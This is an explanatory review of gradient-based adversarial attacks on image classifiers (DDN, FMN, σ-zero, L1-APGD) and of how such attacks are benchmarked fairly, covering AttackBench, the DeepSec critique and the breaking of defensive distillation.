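Work on stronger L2 attacks first targeted the constant c in Carlini and Wagner's attack. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000, so a short search can easily miss the right value.

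Their attack, called DDN, has no such constant. It uses the gradient to choose the direction of the perturbation and a simple rule to choose its length:

1. Add a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, rescaled to a fixed length α.
2. If the image before this step fooled the model, reduce the allowed length ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the whole perturbation to exactly length ε and clip the pixel values.

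The length therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary while the direction improves. One reduction followed by one increase multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so ε shrinks slowly once the two alternate. The 5% comes from the image format, because 100 reductions from a length of 1 bring ε down to about 0.006, or 1.5 grey levels, which is small enough to become a change of one level in one value after rounding.

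Rony and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, using ordinary networks without adversarial training. The median L2 distances were:

| Dataset | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.412 | 2.291 | 1.451 | 1.434 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| ImageNet | 0.398 | 0.266 | 0.323 | 0.319 |

DDN's clearest advantage is speed. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack computed about 21,000 gradients per image and took more than 35 hours for the 1,000 images. DDN with 100 steps took less than 10 minutes and found smaller perturbations, though it failed on 0.4% of the images. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack found slightly smaller perturbations than DDN.

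Rony and colleagues say that DDN beat both other attacks on ImageNet, which is true of the mean distance if DDN runs for at least 300 steps. DeepFool had the lowest median distance, even though its failures were counted as very large distances. DeepFool lost this advantage on adversarially trained networks. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, its median was 5.29 and DDN's was 1.90.

### Following the decision boundary

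PGD, DDN and Carlini and Wagner's attack all start at or near the original image, where a defence may have made the gradients useless. Brendel and colleagues' boundary-following attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to another class, such as the nearest test image with a different predicted label. It finds the decision boundary with a binary search of up to 10 steps between the two images, then moves along the boundary towards the original. Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable at the boundary because the model's prediction changes there.

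At each step, the attack estimates the boundary as a flat surface, using the gradient of the difference between two log-probabilities. It then looks for the step δ that brings the current image x̃ closest to the original x:

minimise ‖x − x̃ − δ‖ₚ

The step must end on the estimated boundary, keep all pixel values in range and be no longer than a set limit, called the trust region. The method doesn't need to search for a constant c, and it works for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity because only the distance in the formula changes.

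A two-pixel example shows how the distance metric affects which perturbation is smallest. Suppose that the boundary consists of all perturbations for which 0.6r₁ + 0.8r₂ = 0.4, and ignore the pixel limits. The smallest L2 perturbation is (0.24, 0.32), which is perpendicular to the boundary. The smallest L-infinity perturbation changes both pixels equally, by about 0.286. The smallest L1 perturbation changes only the second pixel, by 0.5, and is also one of the smallest under L0.

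Brendel and colleagues tested their attack on six models, five of them defended. They tuned the rival attacks extensively and repeated each run five times. Under L2, their attack usually needed only 10 to 20 queries to come close to its final result, whereas Carlini and Wagner's often needed several hundred. Under L-infinity, it overtook PGD after about 10 queries. It also depended less on tuning. Changing its trust region by a factor of 100 worsened its results by less than 15%, while changing the learning rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack by a factor of 10 worsened that attack's results by almost 50%.

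The improvement in distance varied widely between models. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 distances were 0.72 for the new attack, 0.73 for DDN and 0.75 for Carlini and Wagner's. On an undefended ImageNet network, DDN was well behind, at 0.24 compared with 0.13 for the new attack and 0.14 for Carlini and Wagner's. In Rony and colleagues' ImageNet results, which came from a different network, DDN had done better than Carlini and Wagner's attack.

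For L-infinity, Brendel and colleagues chose a separate ε for each model so that the best attack left an accuracy of roughly 50%. Their untargeted attack reduced accuracy by up to 14 points more than PGD did. The 14-point difference was on the undefended ImageNet network at ε = 0.0006, about 0.15 of a grey level, so rounding pixels to whole grey levels would remove the perturbation. The 11-point difference on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, at ε = 0.33, is more relevant in practice and is evidence against the idea that PGD finds nearly everything a gradient-based attack can find.

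The attack made its largest gains on sparse changes. Under L0, Brendel and colleagues compared it with JSMA and with SparseFool, a sparse version of DeepFool that failed on most images. On the CIFAR-10 network, the new attack changed a median of 7 colour values, compared with 107 for JSMA. The comparison left out Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which had already beaten JSMA by a wide margin. Under L1, the new attack's median distance on the adversarially trained MNIST network was about a fifth of that found by EAD, an adaptation of Carlini and Wagner's method.

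### Adapting the allowed distance

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) extended DDN's idea to all four distances. DDN forces every perturbation to have length exactly ε, which makes it hard under L0 or L1 for the search to explore nearby images and find a good direction. The paper's attack, FMN, allows any perturbation of length at most ε and alternates between adjusting the perturbation and adjusting ε.

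The first is ε. Until the attack finds an adversarial example, it estimates how far away the boundary is:

ε = ‖r‖ₚ + L / ‖∇L‖

Here r is the current perturbation and L is the correct class's lead over the strongest other class. The length of the gradient is measured in the dual norm, which is L2 for an L2 attack and L1 for an L-infinity attack. If the lead is 2 and the gradient has length 4, the image must move an estimated 0.5 further. After the first success, FMN shrinks ε by a small fraction whenever the current image fools the model and enlarges it whenever it doesn't. The fraction decreases over time.

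The second is the perturbation. FMN takes a gradient step that reduces L, then projects the result onto the ball of size ε. Under L0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and resets the others to zero. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a variant that starts with no limit on ε and chooses the remaining settings automatically.

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four attacks on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, giving each attack at least 1,000 queries. They first chose the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image. Under L1, FMN's median distances on the three CIFAR-10 models were 3.04, 3.43 and 8.26, compared with 3.75, 4.29 and 8.62 for the boundary-following attack. Under L-infinity, the two attacks were almost equal, and FMN did slightly worse on two MNIST models. Under L2, DDN found a smaller distance than FMN on one MNIST model, 0.79 compared with 0.94.

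FMN had a larger advantage when each attack had to use one setting for a whole dataset. Under L0, it changed a median of 11, 17 and 16 values on the CIFAR-10 models, while the boundary-following attack changed 28, 44 and 32. FMN was also faster under the sparse distances. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it needed 48 queries to come within 10% of its final L1 distance, and the boundary-following attack needed 674. The 10 to 20 queries that Brendel and colleagues reported under L2 therefore don't apply to every distance.

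FMN also matched or beat PGD on two ordinary ImageNet networks, with success rates up to 9.4 percentage points higher under L1. The L-infinity comparison is weak evidence because its ε of 0.0004 is only a tenth of a grey level.

Three research groups ran some of the same L2 attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network and got quite different results. The table gives the median distances.

| Comparison | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | Boundary-following | FMN |
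|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rony and colleagues | 2.11 | 1.90 | not tested | not tested |
| Brendel and colleagues | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 | not tested |
| Pintor and colleagues | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.34 | 1.23 |

The order is the same each time, but the median for Carlini and Wagner's attack doubles from the first row to the last. Rony and colleagues ran the attack with nine searches of up to 10,000 steps, while Pintor and colleagues used nine of up to 250. The shorter search probably explains much of the difference. FMN's 1.23 is lower than the boundary-following attack's 1.34 in the same test but higher than the 1.15 that Brendel and colleagues had found earlier, so the margin between FMN and the boundary-following attack is too small to show which is better on this network.

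### L1: the limits on pixel values

PGD was much weaker under L1 than under the other distances until *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) identified a geometric mistake in how researchers had applied it. An attacker must stay within the L1 budget and also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Earlier L1 versions of PGD first projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped the pixels, and the clipping can waste much of the budget.

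Suppose that two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the L1 budget is 0.4, and a gradient step would raise them by 0.6 and 0.4. Projecting onto the L1 ball reduces both changes by 0.3, to 0.3 and 0.1. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before reaching the maximum of 1, so clipping leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.1, which use half the budget. The exact projection applies the budget and the pixel limit together and gives changes of 0.1 and 0.3, which use the whole budget. Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clipping never ends up further from the original image than the exact projection does, and that it often ends up closer. They also show that the exact projection takes essentially no longer to compute.

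The pixel limits change the best direction for each step as well. On the L1 ball alone, the best attack on a linear score puts the entire budget into the value with the largest gradient. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, that would mean changing one value by 12 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who respects the limits must spread the budget over at least 12 values, and over more than 24 on average if the pixel values are random.

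The resulting attack, L1-APGD, starts by changing a fifth of all values at each step and changes fewer as the search progresses. A second version runs 30% of its steps at three times the budget, 30% at twice the budget and 40% at the true budget. The larger budgets make good regions easier to find before the attack has to meet the true one. On two robust CIFAR-10 models, with 1,000 images and 100 steps, both versions clearly beat the two earlier forms of L1-PGD. The exact projection alone also slightly improved the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein conclude that previous work had overestimated L1 robustness, and built an L1 version of AutoAttack around the new method.

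FMN uses the same two-stage projection under L1 that Croce and Hein criticise. This may weaken FMN less than PGD, because FMN measures each perturbation after clipping and looks for the smallest one instead of trying to use up a fixed budget. The boundary-following attack avoids the problem by including the pixel limits in each step.

### L0: a smooth substitute for counting

Counting changed values gives gradient descent nothing to follow, and Carlini and Wagner worked around this by running their L2 attack again and again. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth function that a gradient can act on directly:

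Σᵢ rᵢ² / (rᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

Each term is close to 1 for a large change and exactly 0 for no change. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, 0.1 as 0.91 and 0.01 as 0.09. A smaller σ brings the sum closer to the true count but flattens it almost everywhere, which weakens the gradient.

The attack minimises a loss plus this sum divided by the number of input values. The loss is the correct class's lead in logits plus 1 while the model classifies the image correctly, and zero once the model misclassifies it. Because the divided sum cannot exceed 1, any adversarial image has a lower total than any image the model still classifies correctly. Cinà and colleagues therefore don't need to search for a constant like Carlini and Wagner's c.

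The smooth function tends to leave many tiny changes, each of which would count in full under L0, so after each gradient step σ-zero resets every change below a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises slightly when the current image fools the model, which removes more changes, and falls when it doesn't. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, σ-zero can change a value again after resetting it, so it can reverse a bad choice.

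Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other sparse attacks, including FMN and the boundary-following attack, on 18 models (two for MNIST, ten for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet). They used the same σ-zero settings on every model and report that it beat all the other attacks in success rate, number of colour values (not pixels) changed, and efficiency. They didn't include Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack among the minimum-norm attacks they tested, and neither did Brendel and colleagues or Pintor and colleagues in their L0 comparisons. The evidence that these newer methods beat the older L0 attack is therefore indirect.

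## What must be held equal when attacks are compared

Three research groups got very different results from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on the same MNIST network, probably because they ran it differently. A gap between the results of two different attacks may likewise come from the attacks or from how they were run. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench* that each new attack appears to beat its predecessors, but that the papers use different models, code and numbers of passes through the model.

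### Nine conditions

The table lists what has to be equal and which attack benefits if it isn't.

| Condition | Example of unequal treatment | Attack that looks too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One attack runs on an undefended network, the other on a defended one | The one on the undefended network |
| Inputs | Each average covers only the images on which that attack succeeded | The one that fails on hard images |
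| Distance and units | A table compares L2 distances, but one attack minimises L-infinity | The one built for L2 |
| Goal | One attack must reach a chosen label, the other any wrong label | The untargeted one |
| Knowledge | One attack uses gradients, the other sees only outputs | The one with gradients |
| Query budget | Both attacks take 100 steps, but one restarts five times | The one with restarts |
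| Tuning effort | Researchers tune their own attack and run the rival on default settings | The tuned one |
| Implementation | Researchers rewrite a rival's code and introduce an error | The one with correct code |
| Result returned | One attack returns the closest adversarial example it found, the other its last image | The one that returns the closest |

Attacks must be compared on the same inputs, but testers often use a random subset of a large dataset, which nobody else can rebuild without a list of the images. AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, stores a SHA-512 hash of each image. Other researchers can use the hashes to check that they have the same images, and the developers don't have to redistribute pictures that may be under licence.

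A single ranking of attacks can be meaningless when the attackers know different things about the target. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 59 black-box attacks and named separate leaders for attackers who see confidence scores, attackers who see only labels, and attackers who build their images on a substitute model. An attacker with a substitute model sends the target no queries while building an image, so giving every attacker the same query limit would not make the attacks comparable. Among substitute-model attacks, the leaders also differed between targeted and untargeted attacks.

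The query budget should be counted in passes through the model, because attacks with the same number of steps can use different numbers of passes. A gradient step normally takes two, one forward to calculate the output and one backward to calculate the gradient. A 100-step attack therefore uses about 200 passes, or about 1,000 if it runs from five starting points. An attack that searches for a constant, such as Carlini and Wagner's c, repeats the whole run for every value it tries.

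A tester can check whether the budget was large enough by running the attack for longer. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) uses one plot, on which PGD's results level off, to answer two items on a checklist for testing defences, which ask whether the attack converged and whether its settings were investigated. The plot is good evidence of convergence but weak evidence that the settings were investigated, because PGD can also level off as a result of a badly chosen step size, as Croce and Hein found.

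Tuning is difficult to equalise because papers often don't report it fully. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting every attack applied, with its settings. The rule for choosing settings also affects the comparison. FMN's lead was smaller when every attack could use its best settings for each image.

The last condition, which result an attack returns, matters most for attacks such as DDN that move back and forth across the decision boundary. Their last image may be classified correctly, or may be further from the original than an earlier adversarial example. A randomised model can also misclassify an image once by chance, so Croce and Hein classified each adversarial example five times and kept the one that the model misclassified most often.

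### How AttackBench matches the attacks

Cinà and colleagues collected about 20 attacks in 102 implementations, counting an implementation separately for each distance. They took the code from six public libraries and, where available, from the attacks' own authors. There were 6 implementations for L0, 21 for L1, 42 for L2 and 33 for L-infinity. All attacks were white-box and untargeted.

Cinà and colleagues ran every implementation on five CIFAR-10 models, using all 10,000 test images, and a smaller selection of implementations on four ImageNet models, using 5,000 images. One model for each dataset was undefended, and the others used different defences. They report 815 experiments in total, but the counts they give for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to only 650.

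Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined. This allows 1,000 steps for an attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per step. Cinà and colleagues enforced the limit without changing the attacks' code by putting a wrapper around the model that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches 2,000, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but gets no new information. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example the attack has found, even if the attack returns a different image.

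Fixed-budget attacks don't minimize the perturbation, so Cinà and colleagues added a search over ε. For L2, the search starts at ε = 1. It halves ε after a success and doubles it after a failure until it has one ε that works and one that doesn't, then tests values in between. Each attack gets ten runs within its 2,000 passes, or about 100 gradient steps per run.

### The optimality score

The benchmark gives each attack a score based on its robustness curve, which plots the model's robust accuracy against ε. The area under the curve is small if the attack finds small perturbations. To judge how small it could be, Cinà and colleagues take the closest adversarial example that any attack in the pool found for each image and draw a second curve from those distances. The score is

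optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ · ε₀ − area under the pool's curve)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the pool fools the model on every image. Both areas are measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores 0. The published formula has ρ(ε₀) instead of ρ, which would be zero for the pool's curve, but the accompanying text makes clear that the term is accuracy on unmodified images.

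Suppose that a pool has only two attacks, A and B, and that the model classifies all four test images correctly before the attacks.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Fooled at ε = 0.35 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Fooled at ε = 0.65 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

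Attacks A and B have equal medians, but B is stronger at ε = 0.35 and A is stronger at ε = 0.65. A researcher could therefore report a tie or a win for either attack by choosing the measure.

To calculate optimality, note that ε₀ is 0.8 and ρ is 1. The area under each curve equals the average distance, with any distance above 0.8 counted as 0.8. The areas are 0.5 for A, 0.525 for B and 0.475 for the pool, so the scores are:

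A: (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.475) = 0.3 / 0.325 ≈ 0.92

B: (0.8 − 0.525) / (0.8 − 0.475) = 0.275 / 0.325 ≈ 0.85

The plain averages give the opposite ranking, 0.55 for A and 0.525 for B. They differ from the scores because A's distance of 1.0 on image 4 counts as only 0.8 in the formula. A would still score 0.92 if it had found no adversarial example for image 4, so it makes sense that the benchmark also reports success rates.

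A score of 1 means only that nothing in the pool did better, not that the attack found the true minimum. If a third attack reached 0.1 on image 1, A's score would fall from 0.92 to 0.86, although A's results hadn't changed. A single hard image can also bring all the scores closer together. If both attacks needed a distance of 5 on image 4, ε₀ would be 5 and both would score about 0.99. Differences between scores are therefore hard to compare across models.

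Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by their average optimality over all the models for a dataset. Averaging prevents an attack from ranking first just because it suits one model, but it can also hide a complete failure on another. Under L-infinity, one implementation of FAB scored 96.6% and 98.4% on two defended CIFAR-10 models and 0.6% on a third. The third model used Xiao and colleagues' defence, against which FAB had already found no adversarial examples in Croce and Hein's tests.

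### Which attacks led

The highest average scores on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Distance | Leader | Next |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | L1-APGD, 90.9 |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9 each | Targeted Auto-PGD, 92.2 |
| L-infinity | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6 | Auto-PGD, 97.5 |

On ImageNet, σ-zero led for L0 with 99.8%, DDN for L2 and targeted Auto-PGD for L-infinity with 99.2%. For L1, the top two changed places, with 98% for Auto-PGD and 97.3% for PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack from 2021.

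The only wide gap on CIFAR-10 was under L0, and that comparison left out Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, as earlier comparisons had. Under L-infinity, the lead of 0.1 points is too small to matter. When Cinà and colleagues processed the images one at a time instead of in batches of 128, ordinary Auto-PGD scored 98.5% and the targeted version 97.7%.

Iterative gradient sign, which dates from 2016, scored 94.6% under L-infinity, three points behind the leader, helped by the search over ε and the wrapper that saved its best result. Much of the apparent progress since 2016 may therefore come from better search procedures around the attack, at least on models like these.

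No attack reached 100% on average, which supports the earlier advice to run several attacks and keep the best result for each image. In their 2025 AAAI paper, Cinà, Rony and colleagues concluded that researchers should test new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

Attacks given the same number of passes can take different amounts of time to run. For L1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD beat PDPGD by less than a point but took about three times as long. VFGA, a sparse attack that stops early, used far fewer passes than σ-zero on CIFAR-10 and still scored 80.2%, but on ImageNet it fooled the models on only 63.6% of the images.

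### One attack, several implementations

Two libraries can implement the same attack with very different results. For L1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with the original code but about 26% with the version in ART, a widely used toolbox. Cinà and colleagues traced the drop to ART's default of five random starting points, compared with one in the original. At about 200 passes per run, five starts can use half of all the passes allowed on a single value of ε. The L1 search starts at ε = 10, so the attack may run out of passes before it has tried any small values.

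On ImageNet, the two best-known versions of Auto-PGD scored very differently. Under L2, the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9% and the original code 36.2%. Under L-infinity, the scores were 97% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the DLR loss by default.

The loss is a plausible cause but may not be the whole explanation. For L2 on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 92.9%, and AdvLib's scores on the five models average about 91%. Croce and Hein also found that the loss made little difference on models trained for L2 robustness. Running the original code with the DLR loss would show whether the loss is the whole explanation.

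Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack varied just as much. The table gives its percentage optimality on three of the CIFAR-10 models and the average over all five.

| Library | Undefended | Adversarial training, calibrated confidence | Adversarial training, extra data | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 81.3 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 77.0 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
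| ART | 84.8 | 88.6 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 44.8 | 84.4 | 64.8 |

A researcher who compared a new attack with the TorchAttacks version on the model with calibrated confidence could claim a large improvement even if the new attack was much weaker than the CleverHans version. Part of the variation comes from how each version uses its passes. The TorchAttacks version stopped after about 460 of its 2,000 passes on that model. ART's version calculates the gradients of two logits separately, so it used about three backward passes per forward pass and took fewer steps.

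Some implementations failed under certain conditions. Foolbox's L0 version of FMN could crash while projecting the perturbation onto the allowed ball. The TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD stopped after one forward pass when it processed images in batches, though it matched the original under L-infinity when it processed them one at a time.

The published score for that failure also shows a problem with the benchmark. Under L2 on the undefended model, the TorchAttacks version was counted as succeeding on 5.2% of the images. It had made no gradient calculations, so these must be images that the model already misclassified. The formula should give it an optimality of zero, but the benchmark lists 66.2%. Scores are therefore unreliable for implementations that mostly failed, but the problem shouldn't affect the leaders, which succeeded on almost every image.

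On the benchmark's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor warn that faulty evaluations may have inflated published results. In their 2025 summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise anyone testing a model to audit the attack code first, especially where safety or regulation depends on the result. The wrapper makes this advice more important because it saves the best image even if the code would have returned a worse one. A tester who runs the same library without the wrapper may get weaker results than the library's score suggests.

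### Whether equal limits are fair

Limiting every attack to the same number of passes can put some at a disadvantage. AttackBench runs attacks with default settings and a limit of 2,000 passes, which suits attacks designed to run for about 1,000 steps. Most library versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack default to 10,000 steps for each value of c, so Cinà and colleagues had to try fewer values of c and run fewer steps for each. An attack cut to a small fraction of its intended length may rank low for that reason alone.

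Cinà and colleagues reply that 1,000 steps is a common budget in the literature and enough for attacks to converge. Without a cap, an attack could win just by using more computation. They also argue that default settings avoid configuration mistakes, and that using them for every attack prevents researchers from tuning their favourite.

The argument about convergence is weaker for Carlini and Wagner's attack than for most others. In their tests, 1,000 steps usually brought the search for a single value of c close to its final result. Under the cap, those 1,000 steps have to cover every value of c the attack tries. Short runs probably also explain why Pintor and colleagues' median distance for this attack was twice the median Rony and colleagues found.

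Even with the cap, the attack's best version came within three points of the leading attack on the undefended CIFAR-10 model and the model trained with extra data. But it was about 17 points behind on Xiao and colleagues' defence, and about 28 behind on a model trained for certified robustness. The published results don't show how much of those gaps a longer search would close.

Default settings caused a clearer distortion for Brendel and colleagues' boundary-following attack, which was among the best in two earlier comparisons but among the worst in AttackBench. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model under L2, Foolbox's version made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, and its success rate of 5.4% was barely above the share of images the model already misclassified. It apparently never found a misclassified image to start from, whereas Brendel and colleagues had supplied one. The low rank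 therefore reflects Foolbox's default starting procedure and is almost no evidence about the attack itself.

AttackBench's developers also have a conflict of interest. They include inventors of σ-zero, DDN and FMN, and Rony co-wrote AdvLib, one of the two libraries that most often supplied the top versions. They chose a budget at which their own attacks work well. But they published the code and results, so others can check the rankings. Attacks by Croce and Hein also lead or share the lead under two of the four distances on CIFAR-10.

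The ranking is useful for a tester who has 2,000 passes per image and no time for tuning. It is less useful for deciding which attack a defence should have to survive, because a real attacker can run a slow attack for as long as it keeps improving. For that purpose, researchers would need to tune each attack with similar effort and report its results at several budgets, up to the point where more passes stop helping.

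### The DeepSec platform

DeepSec (Ling et al., 2019) was an early attempt at a uniform comparison and ran 16 attacks against 13 defences. Carlini (2019) argues in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that DeepSec's results greatly misrepresent both the attacks and the defences.

The most serious problem was how little the attacker knew about the defended models. Ling and colleagues described the tests as white-box, but they built the adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested the defended ones on the same images. The attacks never used the defended models' gradients, or even their outputs. Carlini accepts the results only as evidence of how well adversarial examples transfer from one model to another.

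Some of DeepSec's attack code was also too weak, and all four attacks that Carlini checked had significant flaws. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 in L-infinity, DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for fast gradient sign, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. JSMA succeeded 76% of the time in DeepSec and 95% with an existing public implementation. DeepSec reported 75.6% for iterative gradient sign and 82.4% for PGD, while earlier work had reported 100%.

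DeepSec's version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was flawed too. It used a smaller network, mixed in unmodified images and trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 83. DeepSec then ranked it below a weaker form of adversarial training, which contradicted earlier results.

DeepSec compared two attacks that differed only in whether they took one step or many. Both aimed for the label to which the model gave the lowest probability. Against the adversarially trained network, DeepSec reported that the one-step attack succeeded 39% of the time and the iterative one 16.3%, although the iterative attack is much stronger. The percentages had different denominators because DeepSec tested the defence only on images that had already fooled the undefended model, which left 134 of 1,000 images for the one-step attack and all 1,000 for the iterative one. The one-step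 attack therefore fooled the defended network about 52 times and the iterative attack 163 times.

DeepSec also reported only one run of each attack. When Carlini ran DeepSec's fast gradient sign code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If another attack varied as much, the difference between single runs of the two would have a standard deviation of almost 10 points. Many of the gaps in DeepSec's tables could then be due to chance.

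DeepSec summarised each defence by averaging over attacks under all three distances, with about 50% of the weight on L-infinity, 45% on L2 and 5% on L0. Carlini calls this average uninformative because no attacker would choose a threat model at random. Some defences had claimed robustness under only one of these distances.

The budgets were often too large as well. On CIFAR-10, DeepSec used L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual one. In other tests the budget reached 0.5 or more, which allows an attacker to turn any picture solid grey. On MNIST, an attack succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. This should have alerted the researchers to a problem, because every change permitted at 0.2 is also permitted at 0.6.

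### A shortened AutoAttack

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, the 2026 paper that used a shortened AutoAttack, proposes replacing a classifier's last layer with one that compares an image's features with typical features for each class. It avoids most of DeepSec's mistakes by reporting all its changes to AutoAttack and applying the same shortened test to the original and modified models.

The paper estimates that the shortened test gives robust accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. It argues that comparisons between models remain valid because the settings are identical. This holds only if the shortened test misses about as many vulnerable images on the modified models as on the originals, which there is reason to doubt. The leaderboard has full AutoAttack results only for the original models, and the paper says that the new layer obfuscates gradients,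 which makes a short gradient-based search more likely to fail. To compensate, the paper runs attacks on two substitute models and adds the gradient-free Square Attack.

The reported gains on the two CIFAR datasets range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. With 2,500 test images, a gain of 0.4 points is a net difference of 10 images. Chance could easily produce that difference if the modified model withstood the attack on 60 images where the original failed, but failed on 50 where the original withstood it. The 0.4-point gain would also disappear if the shortened test missed 10 more vulnerable images on the modified model than on the original. For the 5.6-point gain to disappear, the test would have to miss 140 more.

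Leaving out FAB probably mattered least. A more worrying possibility is that the evaluation did not use the targeted version of APGD-DLR, which had been the most dependable part of AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests. The paper lists only "APGD-DLR", which could mean either version. A full AutoAttack run on all 10,000 images would remove most of these doubts, although a defence that obfuscates gradients must also be tested with an attack designed for it.

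## Defences that passed weak attacks and failed stronger ones

Carlini and Wagner built their three attacks to test a defence called defensive distillation. Papernot and colleagues, who also designed the JSMA attack, had reported that distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found an adversarial example for every image they tried. Many later defences failed in much the same way, and researchers have since developed tests that can expose a weak attack.

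### How defensive distillation works

Distillation usually trains a small network to copy a large one, called the teacher. The teacher gives each training image a full set of probabilities instead of a single label. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1", and the small network learns from these soft labels. In defensive distillation, the two networks have the same shape, and the softmax has an extra constant T, the temperature:

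F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender takes four steps:

1. Train the teacher at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Use the teacher, at the same temperature, to calculate soft labels for the training images.
3. Train a second network on the soft labels, still at T = 100.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

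Soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting and so remove the "blind spots" in which adversarial examples were thought to lie. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. The average share of pixels that the attacker had to change rose from 2% to 14%. However, the attack stopped after changing 112 pixels, which is 14% of an MNIST image, so this increase is less impressive than it looks.

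### Why the older attacks failed

Attackers had trouble mainly because the temperature T dropped from 100 in training to 1 at test time. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

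At T = 1, logits this large usually make the gradient round to zero, as in the earlier example of a developer who multiplies all the logits by 100. L-BFGS, DeepFool and fast gradient sign then have no direction to follow. JSMA-F, which uses probabilities, fails for the same reason. Papernot and colleagues had tested the defence with this version of JSMA.

JSMA-Z uses the logits, so its gradients don't vanish, but it weights changes in all logits equally. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, JSMA-Z rejects the pixel. The increase of 15 hardly matters, because that class's probability stays close to zero. Distillation magnifies the logits and makes this mistake more damaging.

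Small corrections made some of these attacks work again. L-BFGS succeeds if the attacker divides the logits by T or uses a logit-based objective. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired JSMA by dividing the logits by T, using the resulting probabilities and choosing one pixel at a time. At T = 100, the repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average.

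Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, so this result doesn't show that distillation makes networks weaker. They also couldn't explain why fast gradient sign still fails after the attacker divides the logits by T.

### Whether distillation added "almost no value"

Carlini and Wagner's own three attacks succeeded on 100% of images under L0, L2 and L-infinity, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation had added "almost no value". The average distances for a random target label were:

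| Dataset | Distance | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

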